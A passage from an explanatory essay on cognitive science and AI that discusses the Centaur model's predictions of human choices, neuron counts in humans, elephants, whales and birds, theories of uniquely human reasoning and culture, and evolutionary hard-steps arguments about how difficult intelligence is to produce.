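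For each choice, the model gives a probability p to the option that the person picked. The team scored it by the average of −ln p, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before tuning and 0.56 for specialised models from psychology. These scores are roughly equivalent to giving the person's choice a probability of 64 per cent for Centaur, 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them. It also made good predictions when the team changed a task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third option to a two-option gambling task.

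Some of Centaur's other behaviour is unlike a person's. Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol and his colleagues found that it could recall as many as 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always give one particular answer. A person who understood the order would have followed it, but Centaur's predictions still tended to match what people had chosen in the original task. It may therefore rely partly on patterns in the sequence of choices, without using the instructions as people do.

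Even a model that passed these tests might not explain human thought. In a 2026 article announced by Radboud University, Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest warn psychologists against treating AI systems as theories of the mind. Tide tables, for comparison, predict high water accurately, but nobody thinks they explain the tides. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) also discusses what happens to a science when its models no longer connect theory with data. Centaur's predictions come from billions of parameters that nobody fully understands, and the predictions don't reveal what procedure a person uses or which neurons carry it out.

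But a good predictor can help scientists find an explanation. Binz and colleagues tested this on an experiment in which people chose between two products using experts' ratings. They used another language model to generate a strategy that people might be following. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the strategy didn't, and used those choices to improve the strategy. The result was a simple, readable rule that predicted choices about as well as Centaur. The team could therefore use Centaur to see how much of the behaviour was predictable, and how much of that the first strategy had missed. However, this was only one small laboratory task, and the rule doesn't explain what happens in brain tissue.

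Centaur also learned only from written versions of experiments, and people may act differently in other settings. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, cite a study of the trolley problem, in which a person must decide whether to sacrifice one life to save several. People's judgements in virtual reality were very different from their judgements about a written description. Carvalho and Lampinen argue that theories will generalise better if researchers use more naturalistic experiments, and models that can handle them.

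### Which explanations are at risk?

The arguments for impossibility are strongest against a complete explanation of one individual. Landgrebe and Smith have good reason to doubt that anyone could measure everything that affects a particular person's thoughts, and Chomsky suspects that what one person says at one moment is a mystery. But science can explain how something works without predicting every case. Meteorologists, for example, understand how storms form but can't forecast next month's weather.

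If van Rooij or Rich and their colleagues are right, explaining everything the human species can do may take an impossibly long time, though their proofs don't show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Van Rooij and colleagues extend their conclusion to whole abilities such as language and perception, and Guerzhoy's objection applies there too. Otherwise, the main risk to a general theory of one ability is cognitive closure, which would block the theory if people lack a concept it needs. Scientists can't assume they have explained a mind just because a machine predicts what it will do, but this gap between prediction and explanation doesn't make any of these explanations impossible.

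## Is the human brain a larger animal brain or a different kind of brain?

The argument from scale assumes that the human brain is mostly a larger version of an animal's brain. If so, people should come first on some measure of brain size. That measure can't be weight, because an African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's. People do come first on the encephalization quotient, which is an animal's brain weight divided by the brain weight expected for its body weight. But capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, even though the apes are more flexible thinkers. The most promising measure is the number of neurons, especially in the cortex.

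### Counting neurons

To count neurons by Suzana Herculano-Houzel's blending method, researchers grind up preserved tissue in a salty detergent, as *All brains are made of this* explains. This breaks the outer membranes of the cells but leaves the nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so they mix the liquid evenly, count the nuclei in a small sample, and use a stain to see which ones came from neurons:

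neurons = nuclei per millilitre × millilitres of liquid × fraction of nuclei from neurons

The method is quick and doesn't depend on choosing typical slices of brain, but it destroys the connections, so it can't show whether two brains are wired alike.

*Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* reports that the relationship between a brain's weight and its number of neurons varies from one order of mammals to another. Primate brains have unusually many neurons for their weight. The human brain stands out for its total number of neurons, but *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that it has the weight expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and the expected ratio of cortical neurons to those in the cerebellum and elsewhere.

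*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports a count of the neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant. The elephant had three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The researchers suggest that elephants may need these neurons to control the trunk and communicate with very low sounds.

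| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |
| Chimpanzee | about 28 billion | 6 to 7 billion | estimates in common use |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |

People are well ahead on the cortical count, but Herculano-Houzel first proposed that ability depends on the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. An elephant has about three times as many of those as a person. After the elephant count, her group emphasised the cortex alone. They may be right, but they adjusted the hypothesis to fit the elephant, so the elephant can't be an independent test of it.

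Whales could provide a better test. According to *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, researchers using a different, slice-based method estimated that a pilot whale's cortex has over 37 billion neurons, more than twice the human number. Herculano-Houzel's group expects only about 3 billion, judging from related animals. If the higher figure is right, either the number of cortical neurons is a poor guide to ability or pilot whales are much more intelligent than anyone has recognized. Even human counts vary considerably. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with average cortical counts of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons.

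### How could more of the same produce new abilities?

Only humans have language and mathematics, so anyone who attributes human intelligence to scale has to explain how a difference in quantity could produce these abilities. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that the human brain can store more information per second than other animals' brains and pass more of it between systems such as memory and attention. They believe a small increase in this capacity can allow a brain to detect new kinds of pattern.

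Suppose an animal sees the sequence ABAB. If it can keep all four letters in mind, it can notice that AB repeats. If it can keep only three, it has AB or ABA, and neither contains a repetition. Cantlon and Piantadosi explored this with a computer model that looks for the shortest rule that would produce a sequence. For abbabbabb, one such rule is

repeat(pair(a, pair(b, b)), 3)

This joins b to b, puts a in front, and repeats the result three times. Finding a rule helps only if the rule is shorter than the sequence. Sequences of up to four or five items generally had no shorter rule, so even a perfect learner could only memorise them. With more memory, the model began to find rules it could extend to new sequences.

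The model already had operations such as "repeat" and "pair", though. A learner without anything like "repeat" might remember a long sequence and still miss the pattern, so the result doesn't show that memory is all an animal lacks.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a theorem from computer science. For an input of n symbols, a computer whose memory grows more slowly than log(log n) can recognise only "regular" patterns, which need a fixed amount of memory however long the input is. The pattern "ab, repeated any number of times" is regular, but "some number of a's followed by the same number of b's" is not, because the computer has to count the a's. A little more memory therefore makes a new kind of task possible. But the theorem is about memory that grows with the input, while apes and people both have brains of a fixed size, so it can't show that people have crossed such a threshold and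 apes haven't.

Experiments with animals are more direct evidence. In one task, the subject has to find food under the odd one out of three objects. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90 per cent accuracy, and monkeys took 3,508. Children aged three to five took 203, and six-year-olds took 96. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials.

Another study compared a two-year-old bonobo with a two-year-old child. Both had heard English and used a keyboard of symbols since they were three months old. Over nine months, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes, or units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo could tell "put some water in the coke" from "put some coke in the water", but had trouble when asked to hand over two foods at once. Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that he understood some grammar but was limited by his memory.

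These results fit a limit on capacity, but they don't show what causes it. Chimpanzees needed about 11 times as many trials as young children, but people have only about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. Better wiring could also make children faster learners. Cantlon and Piantadosi admit that capacity is hard to measure. The theory will be hard to test until someone measures capacity separately from the tasks it is supposed to explain.

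Their biological explanation also needs some adjustment. They propose that human evolution made the cortex denser, but Herculano-Houzel and colleagues report 21,450 neurons per milligram of cortical grey matter in humans and up to 122,232 in the mouse. The human cortex is unusual for its total number of neurons.

### Do people reason in a way that animals can't?

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that human minds differ from animal minds in kind. Many animals can learn that two things look alike, but Penn and colleagues think only people can compare relationships by the roles things play in them. Even a preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although birds don't look like dogs. Penn and colleagues think evolution added a new system for representing such roles to a brain that otherwise resembled an ape's. They believe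 this system underlies human language, causal reasoning and understanding of other minds.

Animals do pass tests that seem to require comparing relationships. In one, an animal that has been shown AA should choose BB over CD, and one that has been shown EF should choose GH over JJ. Apes, baboons and pigeons have all passed some version of it. Penn and colleagues reply that the animals may simply be judging how varied each display is. A common measure of variety is entropy:

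H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of items of kind i. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0, and 16 different ones have an entropy of 4. With only two icons, "same" still has an entropy of 0 but "different" has an entropy of 1, so an animal relying on variety should find "different" harder to recognise.

That happened in an experiment with two baboons and two people. All four learned the task with 16 icons. When the researchers reduced the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons did as well as before on "same" but could only guess on "different". The experiment tested only two baboons, but their pattern of errors is hard to explain if they understood sameness and difference as people do.

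The journal published the article with replies from other scientists. *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* (Bownds, 2008) describes most of these replies as vigorous opposition. Some pointed to flexible reasoning in dolphins and birds. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) thought the article's authors might have been too quick to dismiss animals' abilities, even though his own experiments had supplied much of the evidence about entropy. Gardner, whose reply was printed next to Gentner and Christie's (2008), objected that in nearly all the cited comparisons of children and chimpanzees, the tester could have unintentionally given the answer away.

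Gentner and Christie agreed that relational reasoning is central to human intelligence, but thought it and language develop together, each strengthening the other. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, likewise accepted that animals don't reason this way and asked whether people do because they have symbols. Some evidence suggests that symbols help. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that chimpanzees find it easier to compare relationships once they have learned tokens for "same" and "different", and children under four succeed at some relational tasks only when they have words for the relations. If learning tokens is enough to help chimpanzees, their brains may not lack a part needed for relational reasoning. But the tokens may make the task easier by letting chimpanzees match one token with another instead of comparing the relationships themselves.

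### Genes and the layout of the cortex

The best-known human-specific genes seem to affect the number of neurons, whereas we might expect a new system for reasoning to require human genes that build it. In 2015 Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues reported that a gene called ARHGAP11B makes the cells that produce cortical neurons multiply. When they added it to mouse embryos, some developed folds in their normally smooth cortex. In 2018 two other groups found that a family of genes called NOTCH2NL keeps such cells dividing for longer before they turn into neurons. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* proposes that extra copies of another stretch of DNA drove the growth of monkey, ape and human brains, though this is still a hypothesis.

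These findings favour the view that the human brain is a larger animal brain, but only moderately. A gene that changes when neurons form, or for how long, may also change how they connect, and researchers can see an enlarged or folded cortex far more easily than a subtle change in its circuits.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that the cortex didn't grow simply by adding identical columns of neurons. They found 10,752 neurons beneath each square millimetre of cortex in the elephant, 80,064 in people and 122,998 in the squirrel monkey. Researchers had reported in 1980 that the number was about the same in different mammals, as if the cortex had grown that way.

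That doesn't rule out a common way of learning, since circuits can do similar work with different numbers of neurons. In newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT redirected signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The hearing cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, much as the visual cortex does, although the cells were arranged in a less orderly way. So the cortex seems flexible in what it can learn, but not exactly the same everywhere.

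### Clever animals with small brains

The abilities of crows and parrots fit their neuron counts better than their brain weights. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found about 1.9 billion neurons in a blue-and-yellow macaw's pallium, the bird equivalent of the cortex. A rhesus monkey has about 1.7 billion neurons in its cortex, but its brain weighs roughly four times as much as the macaw's. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that members of the crow family can match relationships between shapes, colours or sizes, and learn nested sequences of symbols at least as well as macaque monkeys.

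Birds manage this without a six-layered cortex. Most neurons in a bird's pallium sit in clusters, so the mammalian layout can't be essential to these abilities. Birds and mammals may still share important finer details. In 2020 researchers found that nerve fibres in parts of the pigeon and owl pallium cross in a grid, somewhat like the layers and columns of a mammal's cortex.

Bees are a harder case for explanations based on neuron counts, because they have only about a million neurons. *same difference* (Lee, 2001) describes an experiment in which Martin Giurfa and his colleagues trained honeybees in a Y-shaped maze. Each bee saw a pattern or colour at the entrance and got sugar only if it then chose the arm that displayed the same one. In a later review, Giurfa reports that bees can also learn the rules "different" and "above or below", transfer what they learn from one sense to another,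 and do very simple arithmetic.

Penn and colleagues' objection to the animal tests applies here too. A bee could solve the maze by detecting whether a stimulus feels familiar. Neurons often respond less to something they have just responded to, and the bee could learn to use that difference as a signal. This would explain how the bee applies the rule to patterns it has never seen, but the same signal wouldn't help it understand that a nest and a doghouse are both homes.

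Bees also save work by moving. *A neuromorphic model of active vision* (MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues, 2025) simulates a bee flying sideways past a pattern and taking five overlapping snapshots of it. The model delays the signals from the earlier snapshots so that all five reach the same neuron together. It has just 50 of these neurons to represent the whole scan. The researchers first showed the model flowers and natural scenes without any reward, and the neurons became tuned to lines moving at particular angles.

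They then used rewards and punishments to train 20 simulated bees to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign. The simulated bees did best when they scanned only the lower half or the lower left corner at a normal flying speed, and worse when they scanned the whole pattern, flew faster or stayed still. Real bumblebees also concentrate on one part of each shape, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Bumblebees Reveal a Smart Shortcut for Visual Recognition* (2025).

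In the University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI*, researcher Lars Chittka says that asking whether brain size predicts intelligence makes no sense without knowing what computations a task requires. The study's bee simulation supports him, since a few well-chosen movements made the task much easier. But the researchers chose those movements, so the model doesn't explain how a bee discovers where to look. They also say the model's delays simplify what happens in a real bee. The model has learned only a handful of visual tasks, so the university's claims about revolutionising AI go well beyond the evidence.

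### How much do people owe to culture?

Perhaps human brains aren't very special, and people are clever mainly because they learn from one another. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich takes roughly this view. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes a shared "cultural brain", in which communities pass on and improve what they know over generations, so nobody has to reinvent farming or the number zero. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that an adult knows about 12.5 million bits (1.6 megabytes) of information about language, most of which has to come from other people.

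Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested a related idea, that people evolved special social skills which let them absorb their culture. If social skills came first, young children should beat apes mainly on social tasks, whereas if people were just more intelligent in general, children should beat apes on every task. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved space, quantities, causes and tools, and the social ones involved communicating, copying and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do.

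| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks overall** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Fetching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Using a noise to find a hidden reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **Social tasks overall** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to a cup to get a reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children did much better on the social ones. However, copying, tested in only three trials, counts for a third of the social score. Without it, the children average about 69 per cent and the chimpanzees about 49 per cent, which roughly halves the gap. The children also did better on most of the physical tasks that required working out a cause. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that people may be specially good at understanding hidden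 causes, including what others are thinking, rather than at social tasks as such.

The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, the children had been using language for about a year, and all the testers were human. Herrmann and colleagues found no sign that the apes were uncomfortable, and the children were shyer. They also mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, so good social scores don't require a large brain.

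The tie on physical tasks is hard to explain by neuron counts alone. Nearly all of a person's cortical neurons are in place at birth, so these children already had more than twice as many as the chimpanzees and still did no better. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that usable capacity keeps growing, and that children become able to combine four items in one rule between the ages of three and five. If they are right, capacity must depend on how the neurons mature and what the child has learned, as well as on the number of neurons.

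Culture can't explain everything either. The bonobo and the child grew up with similar exposure to language, but only the child began to speak in longer sentences. Something in the human brain must let children use what others teach them. It could be greater capacity, a system for reasoning about relationships, an interest in other people, or some combination, but none of these experiments cleanly separates these possibilities.

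### What this would mean for machines

If scale explains most of the difference, a machine that really matched a chimpanzee would be close to human level, since people have only about two and a half times as many cortical neurons. A machine that matched a mouse would have much further to go, because a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons. Cantlon and Piantadosi find some support for scale in the history of AI. In speech recognition, chess and computer vision, simpler methods with more computing power eventually beat systems built on expert knowledge. Some abilities appeared only in models with billions of parameters. But engineers also changed the design of their networks as they enlarged them, so this history doesn't separate the effects of scale from those of architecture.

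If people have a reasoning system that animals lack, enlarging an animal-like machine might never be enough, and nobody could predict when engineers would find the missing part. But they might not have to design it. In 2023 Keith Holyoak, who co-wrote *Darwin's mistake*, reported with Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu that the language model GPT-3 matched or beat students on most of the analogy problems they tested. Other researchers found that similar models did much worse when the problems used an unfamiliar alphabet. Still, GPT-3 acquired whatever skill it had by learning to predict text, without engineers giving it a special component for analogies.

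If culture explains most of the difference, text could give a machine much of what people have learned over thousands of years. The machine wouldn't have to match a bee, a crow and a chimpanzee first, so its failures at animal tasks would be weak evidence of how close it was to human-level reasoning. It would still need to learn well enough to use the text, as the bonobo's difficulties with language suggest. It would also need another way to learn what people usually teach by showing, such as how to tie a knot or calm a crying baby.

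## Does evolution show which abilities are hard to produce?

Comparing living animals hasn't settled how big the step from ape to person was, and some researchers look instead at how long each ability took to evolve. The best-known argument of this kind comes from Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who built insect-like walking robots. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he noted that life existed for about 3 billion years before the first fish, while people, farming and writing all arrived very recently. He concluded that language, reasoning and expert knowledge are "pretty simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He thought the hard part was this essence, by which he meant sensing a changing world well enough to move around in it, stay alive and reproduce.

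### Brooks's dates

Some of Brooks's dates have since changed. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) dates the oldest possible chemical traces of life to about 3.7 billion years ago. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) puts evidence of oxygen from photosynthesis as far back as 2.9 billion years ago. The other present dates in the table are commonly used round figures.

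| First appearance | Brooks's date (years ago) | Present date (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 3.5 billion | about 3.7 billion |
| Photosynthesis | 2.5 billion | at least 2.9 billion |
| Vertebrates | 550 million | about 520 million |
| Reptiles | 370 million | about 320 million |
| Mammals | 250 million | about 225 million |
| Primates | 120 million | about 66 million |
| People | 2.5 million | 2.8 million for the genus *Homo*, 300,000 for *Homo sapiens* |
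| Farming | 19,000 | about 12,000 |

Most of the corrections make the later stages shorter, which helps Brooks. The last common ancestor of people and chimpanzees lived about 6 million years ago, the date used by Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* So the human line's share of the time since the first vertebrates is

6 million / 520 million ≈ 1.2 per cent

*Homo sapiens* alone accounts for about 0.06 per cent.

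### Why a quick step may not be an easy one

It is fairer to time evolution from the first vertebrates than from the first cells. Bacteria can sense chemicals and swim, but nervous systems are less than a billion years old. Mills and colleagues argue that animals couldn't have evolved during the first 52 per cent of Earth's history because the air contained almost no oxygen. A delay of more than 2 billion years caused by low oxygen doesn't show that eyes or legs are hard to design.

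Even among animals, the time a change takes depends on much more than its difficulty. A standard approximation in population genetics gives the average wait for one particular helpful mutation to appear and take hold:

wait in years ≈ g / (2N × u × 2s)

Here g is the length of a generation in years, N is the population size, u is the chance that the mutation occurs in any one copy of the gene, and s is the advantage it gives. Suppose u is 1 in 100 million and s is 1 per cent. The wait is about 6 million years in a population of 10,000 with 25-year generations, but two and a half years in a billion insects that breed once a year, even though the mutation is equally "difficult" in both cases.

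This partly supports Brooks. Our ancestors were few and bred slowly, so 6 million years gave them little time for a long series of rare mutations that had to occur in order. But the advantage s matters too, and the drawbacks of intelligence often outweigh its benefits. Shulman and Bostrom point out that larger brains use more energy and can delay maturity, and that an animal likely to die young has little time to benefit from learning. An ability may therefore appear late because it seldom helped, even if evolution could easily have produced it.

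The human line also started with a great deal already in place, including eyes, hands, memory and social life. Brooks allowed for this by calling reasoning simple *once* the rest is available, but that leaves open when to start measuring how long the human step took. His argument depends on starting only when our ancestors were about to succeed. Watson, who counts the step as unlikely, sees no fundamental reason why a technologically able species couldn't have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. If he is right, the step took up to 500 million years.

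Others have questioned whether language and reasoning are simple additions. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed with Brooks that creatures can do a surprising amount without reasoning if their senses are tuned to the task, but argued that there is a limit to what they can do without concepts. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, go much further and propose that only two steps in the history of life were truly hard, the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language.

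Their reason is that a code is useless without something to interpret it. A new word doesn't help the speaker if nobody understands it, and the ability to understand words doesn't help a listener if nobody uses them. If C is the code and I is its interpreter, each depends on the other:

I = f(C) and C = g(I)

Evolution has to reach a pair that satisfies both conditions at once and stays stable despite noise and misunderstanding. Prokopenko and colleagues compare this to following a narrow path from which small deviations grow, so most populations would fail. They offer this as a conjecture and don't estimate the odds. Animals also have simple alarm calls, which may have made success more likely than the comparison implies. But even if the odds were low, a lucky population could succeed quickly, so the short history of language doesn't show that language was easy to evolve.

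### If blind evolution did it, can engineers?

Other writers use evolution to argue that human-level intelligence as a whole can't be too hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared it in 1976 with flight, which birds, bats and insects had demonstrated long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a similar argument in 2010. Shulman and Bostrom spell out the steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
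2. If so, producing it wasn't extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it wasn't extremely hard for evolution, it isn't extremely hard for engineers.
4. So engineers will probably produce it before long.

Unlike evolution, engineers can select directly for intelligence and avoid repeatedly testing mutations that always kill. But step 3 still needs separate evidence that engineers are good at this kind of search. They could try to repeat evolution on computers, but Shulman and Bostrom estimate that without enormous efficiency gains this would require more computation than even a century of hardware progress could supply.

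Their main objection is to step 2. However unlikely intelligence is to evolve, anyone who asks about it must live on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions for making an observation determine what the observer can see.

For a small example, imagine two possible worlds, each with 1,000 planets that have life. In the common world, intelligent beings evolve on 900 of the planets, and in the rare world on only one. Before looking, we consider the two worlds equally likely. If a probe lands on a planet chosen at random and finds intelligent beings, the odds shift strongly towards the common world:

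(900 / 1,000) / (1 / 1,000) = 900 to 1

The beings on that planet can't reason in the same way. In either world, all of the intelligent beings find that intelligence evolved on their planet. The chance of that observation is 1 in both cases, so the odds stay even:

1 / 1 = even odds

This calculation relies on the self-sampling assumption, that we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Some philosophers add the self-indication assumption, that our existence is evidence for worlds with more observers like us. The common world has 900 times as many, so the odds go back to 900 to 1 in its favour.

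There is a similar dispute about the origin of life. According to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), Whitmire argues that we should judge the evidence as if life hadn't yet begun. Earth was then no different from any other suitable planet, so life's appearance here is informative after all. Applying this argument to intelligence would put us in the same position as the probe.

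The self-indication assumption would rescue the argument for engineers, but it leads to very strong conclusions. Shulman and Bostrom show that, under it, anyone who thinks there is even a tiny chance of infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of it. They also show that the assumption would all but rule out the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, even if the biological evidence favoured that hypothesis a trillion trillion to one. It seems unwise to let our existence alone outweigh that much evidence, so the details of what evolved, and when, still matter.

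### Abilities that evolved more than once

The selection effect guarantees that intelligence, and whatever it required, evolved at least once, but not that a useful ability also evolved in animals that aren't our ancestors. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example, since humans could have evolved even if bats hadn't developed it. If echolocation evolves on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets like ours, finding it here multiplies the odds of the second possibility over the first by 100.

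The same reasoning applies to animal intelligence. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny, worm-like creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Our line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Apes use tools too, so evolution has produced this kind of flexible behaviour several times. Mills and colleagues cite an estimate that image-forming eyes may have evolved about 40 times.

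This is good evidence that the step from a simple nervous system to a clever animal isn't extraordinarily unlikely. But these animals may also share some luck, because their common ancestor already had neurons. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once, but some biologists disagree. In 2014 Leonid Moroz and colleagues argued from a comb jelly's genome that neurons evolved twice, which would make them look easier to produce. The question is still open. The ancestor may also have had some less visible feature that made large brains possible later. Similarly, all animals with eyes use light-sensitive proteins and some control genes that they inherited from a shared ancestor.

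An octopus's intelligence might also come from a design that can't develop much further. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to a chess program, which can beat people at chess but can't easily learn anything else. Shulman's slides list three explanations that all fit the animal evidence: human intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, it may be hard to reach from the level of a chimpanzee or crow, or the worm-like ancestor may by luck have had a brain that was unusually easy to extend.

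The fact that only people reached human-level intelligence also doesn't settle how hard it is to evolve, because the first species to reach it may stop others from following. People have driven many species to extinction, perhaps including the Neanderthals, and now occupy the place in nature that another tool-making species would need.

### Timing and the hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of our arrival to argue that intelligence is rare. People appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. Carter saw no reason for the time needed for intelligence to evolve to be close to the lifetime of a star. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) illustrates how rarely unrelated timescales match. Of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides, only 38 have a half-life within a factor of ten of Earth's year.

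Carter argued that if intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took far longer, hardly any planets would produce it in time, and those that did would tend to do so late. He thought the second case fitted our situation better and proposed that our evolution included one or two "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the time available.

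Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson about the timing of such steps. Thieves have an hour to open a row of locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. Suppose two of the locks are very hard, with tiny chances a and b of opening in any given minute. The chance that they open in minutes 10 and 40 is about a × b, and so is the chance that they open in minutes 35 and 36. Every pair of minutes is equally likely, whatever a and b are, so we can't tell from the successful thieves' times which lock was harder. In Hanson's example with five locks, even one that would normally take a million years opens in an average of 12 to 18 minutes when the thief succeeds.

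Brooks's argument has a serious problem. If people could exist only after some very unlikely changes, we can infer almost nothing about how unlikely those changes were from how long they took.

The timing can still limit how many hard steps there were. If there are n of them and a planet is habitable for a period t_h, the average time at which step m occurs on the successful planets is

t_m = m × t_h / (n + 1)

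Earth will probably become too hot for complex life in about a billion years, long before the Sun's 10-billion-year life ends. If Earth is habitable for t_h = 5.7 billion years and evolution needs n = 4 steps to produce people, the expected time of the last step is 4.56 billion years, close to when people appeared. With many more steps, we would expect to have arrived closer to the end of the habitable period. If all n steps finish by t_h, the chance that they finish by an earlier time t is (t / t_h)ⁿ. With t at 4.5 billion years and t_h at 5.6 billion, that chance is about 21 per cent for seven steps but only about 3 in 10 billion for a hundred.

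In the model, two hard steps are also unlikely to occur very close together. With four steps in 5.7 billion years, any particular pair of neighbouring steps has about a 0.4 per cent chance (4 × 6 / 5,700) of being less than 6 million years apart. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that there was probably at most one hard step after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. That one step could still have been extremely unlikely.

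Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, at fairly even intervals, as Carter's model would suggest. But a change may look unique because other lineages that made it died out, or because the first to succeed left no room for others. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* turned captured bacteria into structures for photosynthesis 90 to 140 million years ago, much as the ancestors of plants had done earlier. Biologists long thought this had happened only once. Only three such amoeba species are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, we probably wouldn't know about them.

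Mills and colleagues explain the timing of human evolution mainly by changes in the environment. People need at least 53 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88 per cent. Earth has reliably had that much for only about the last 9 per cent of its history. We may have arrived late because Earth couldn't have supported us earlier, in which case our timing doesn't show that intelligence is rare. They offer this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have disproved it.

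Watson, who has worked on the model for years, replied by adding these environmental delays to it. If they total D years, the expected time of the last step becomes

t_n = (n × t_h + D) / (n + 1)

With a delay of 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls from four hard steps to between two and three. Watson suggests oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and the emergence of people. Astronomers may eventually be able to test the first of these by looking for planets whose air contains both oxygen and methane, a sign of widespread photosynthesis. If they find many, at least that step will look much easier, but they still won't know how hard it is for a mind that can reason to evolve.

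### From no brain to animal, and from animal to human

We can't tell from the evolutionary record how hard it was to get from no neurons to the first nervous system, unless Moroz is right that this happened twice. But several lines of animals later went from simple nervous systems to good perception, skilled movement and flexible learning, so these abilities are probably not extremely unlikely once neurons exist. That is nearly the opposite of what Brooks needs, because these are the abilities he called hard. They may still take a lot of engineering. Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is easy to get machines to do some adult reasoning but hard to give them the perception and movement of a small child, is evidence of that, though from machines rather than evolution.

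The step from animal to human is much harder to rank by difficulty. It was quick once it began, but it happened only once, and we couldn't have observed a world in which it didn't happen. That history fits both an easy step and a nearly impossible one. The short time between apes and people therefore doesn't support the argument from scale, which holds that only a little more of what apes already had was needed.

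Even if a step was hard for evolution, it might not be hard for engineers. The unlikely part might have been a new way for brains to reason, which engineers would also have to find. But it might have been a rare combination of free hands, a long childhood and a habitat where a large brain's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, which engineers don't have to wait for.

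## Must machines match a cat before they can match a person?

Moravec's paradox comes from *Mind Children* (1988), in which Hans Moravec wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Some researchers go further and argue that machines will have to match an animal before they can match a person.

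Like Rodney Brooks, Moravec explained this by evolution. In his view, abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old and relied on about a billion years of inherited knowledge of how to see and move. People underestimate how hard these skills are because nearly everyone has them.

### Moravec's own timetable

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalls the shock of the early 1970s, when laboratories first connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs for pure reasoning did about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. By 1991 his university had two chess computers ranked among the world's top 100 players, but the only machines engineers could build to move the pieces were still complex and unreliable.

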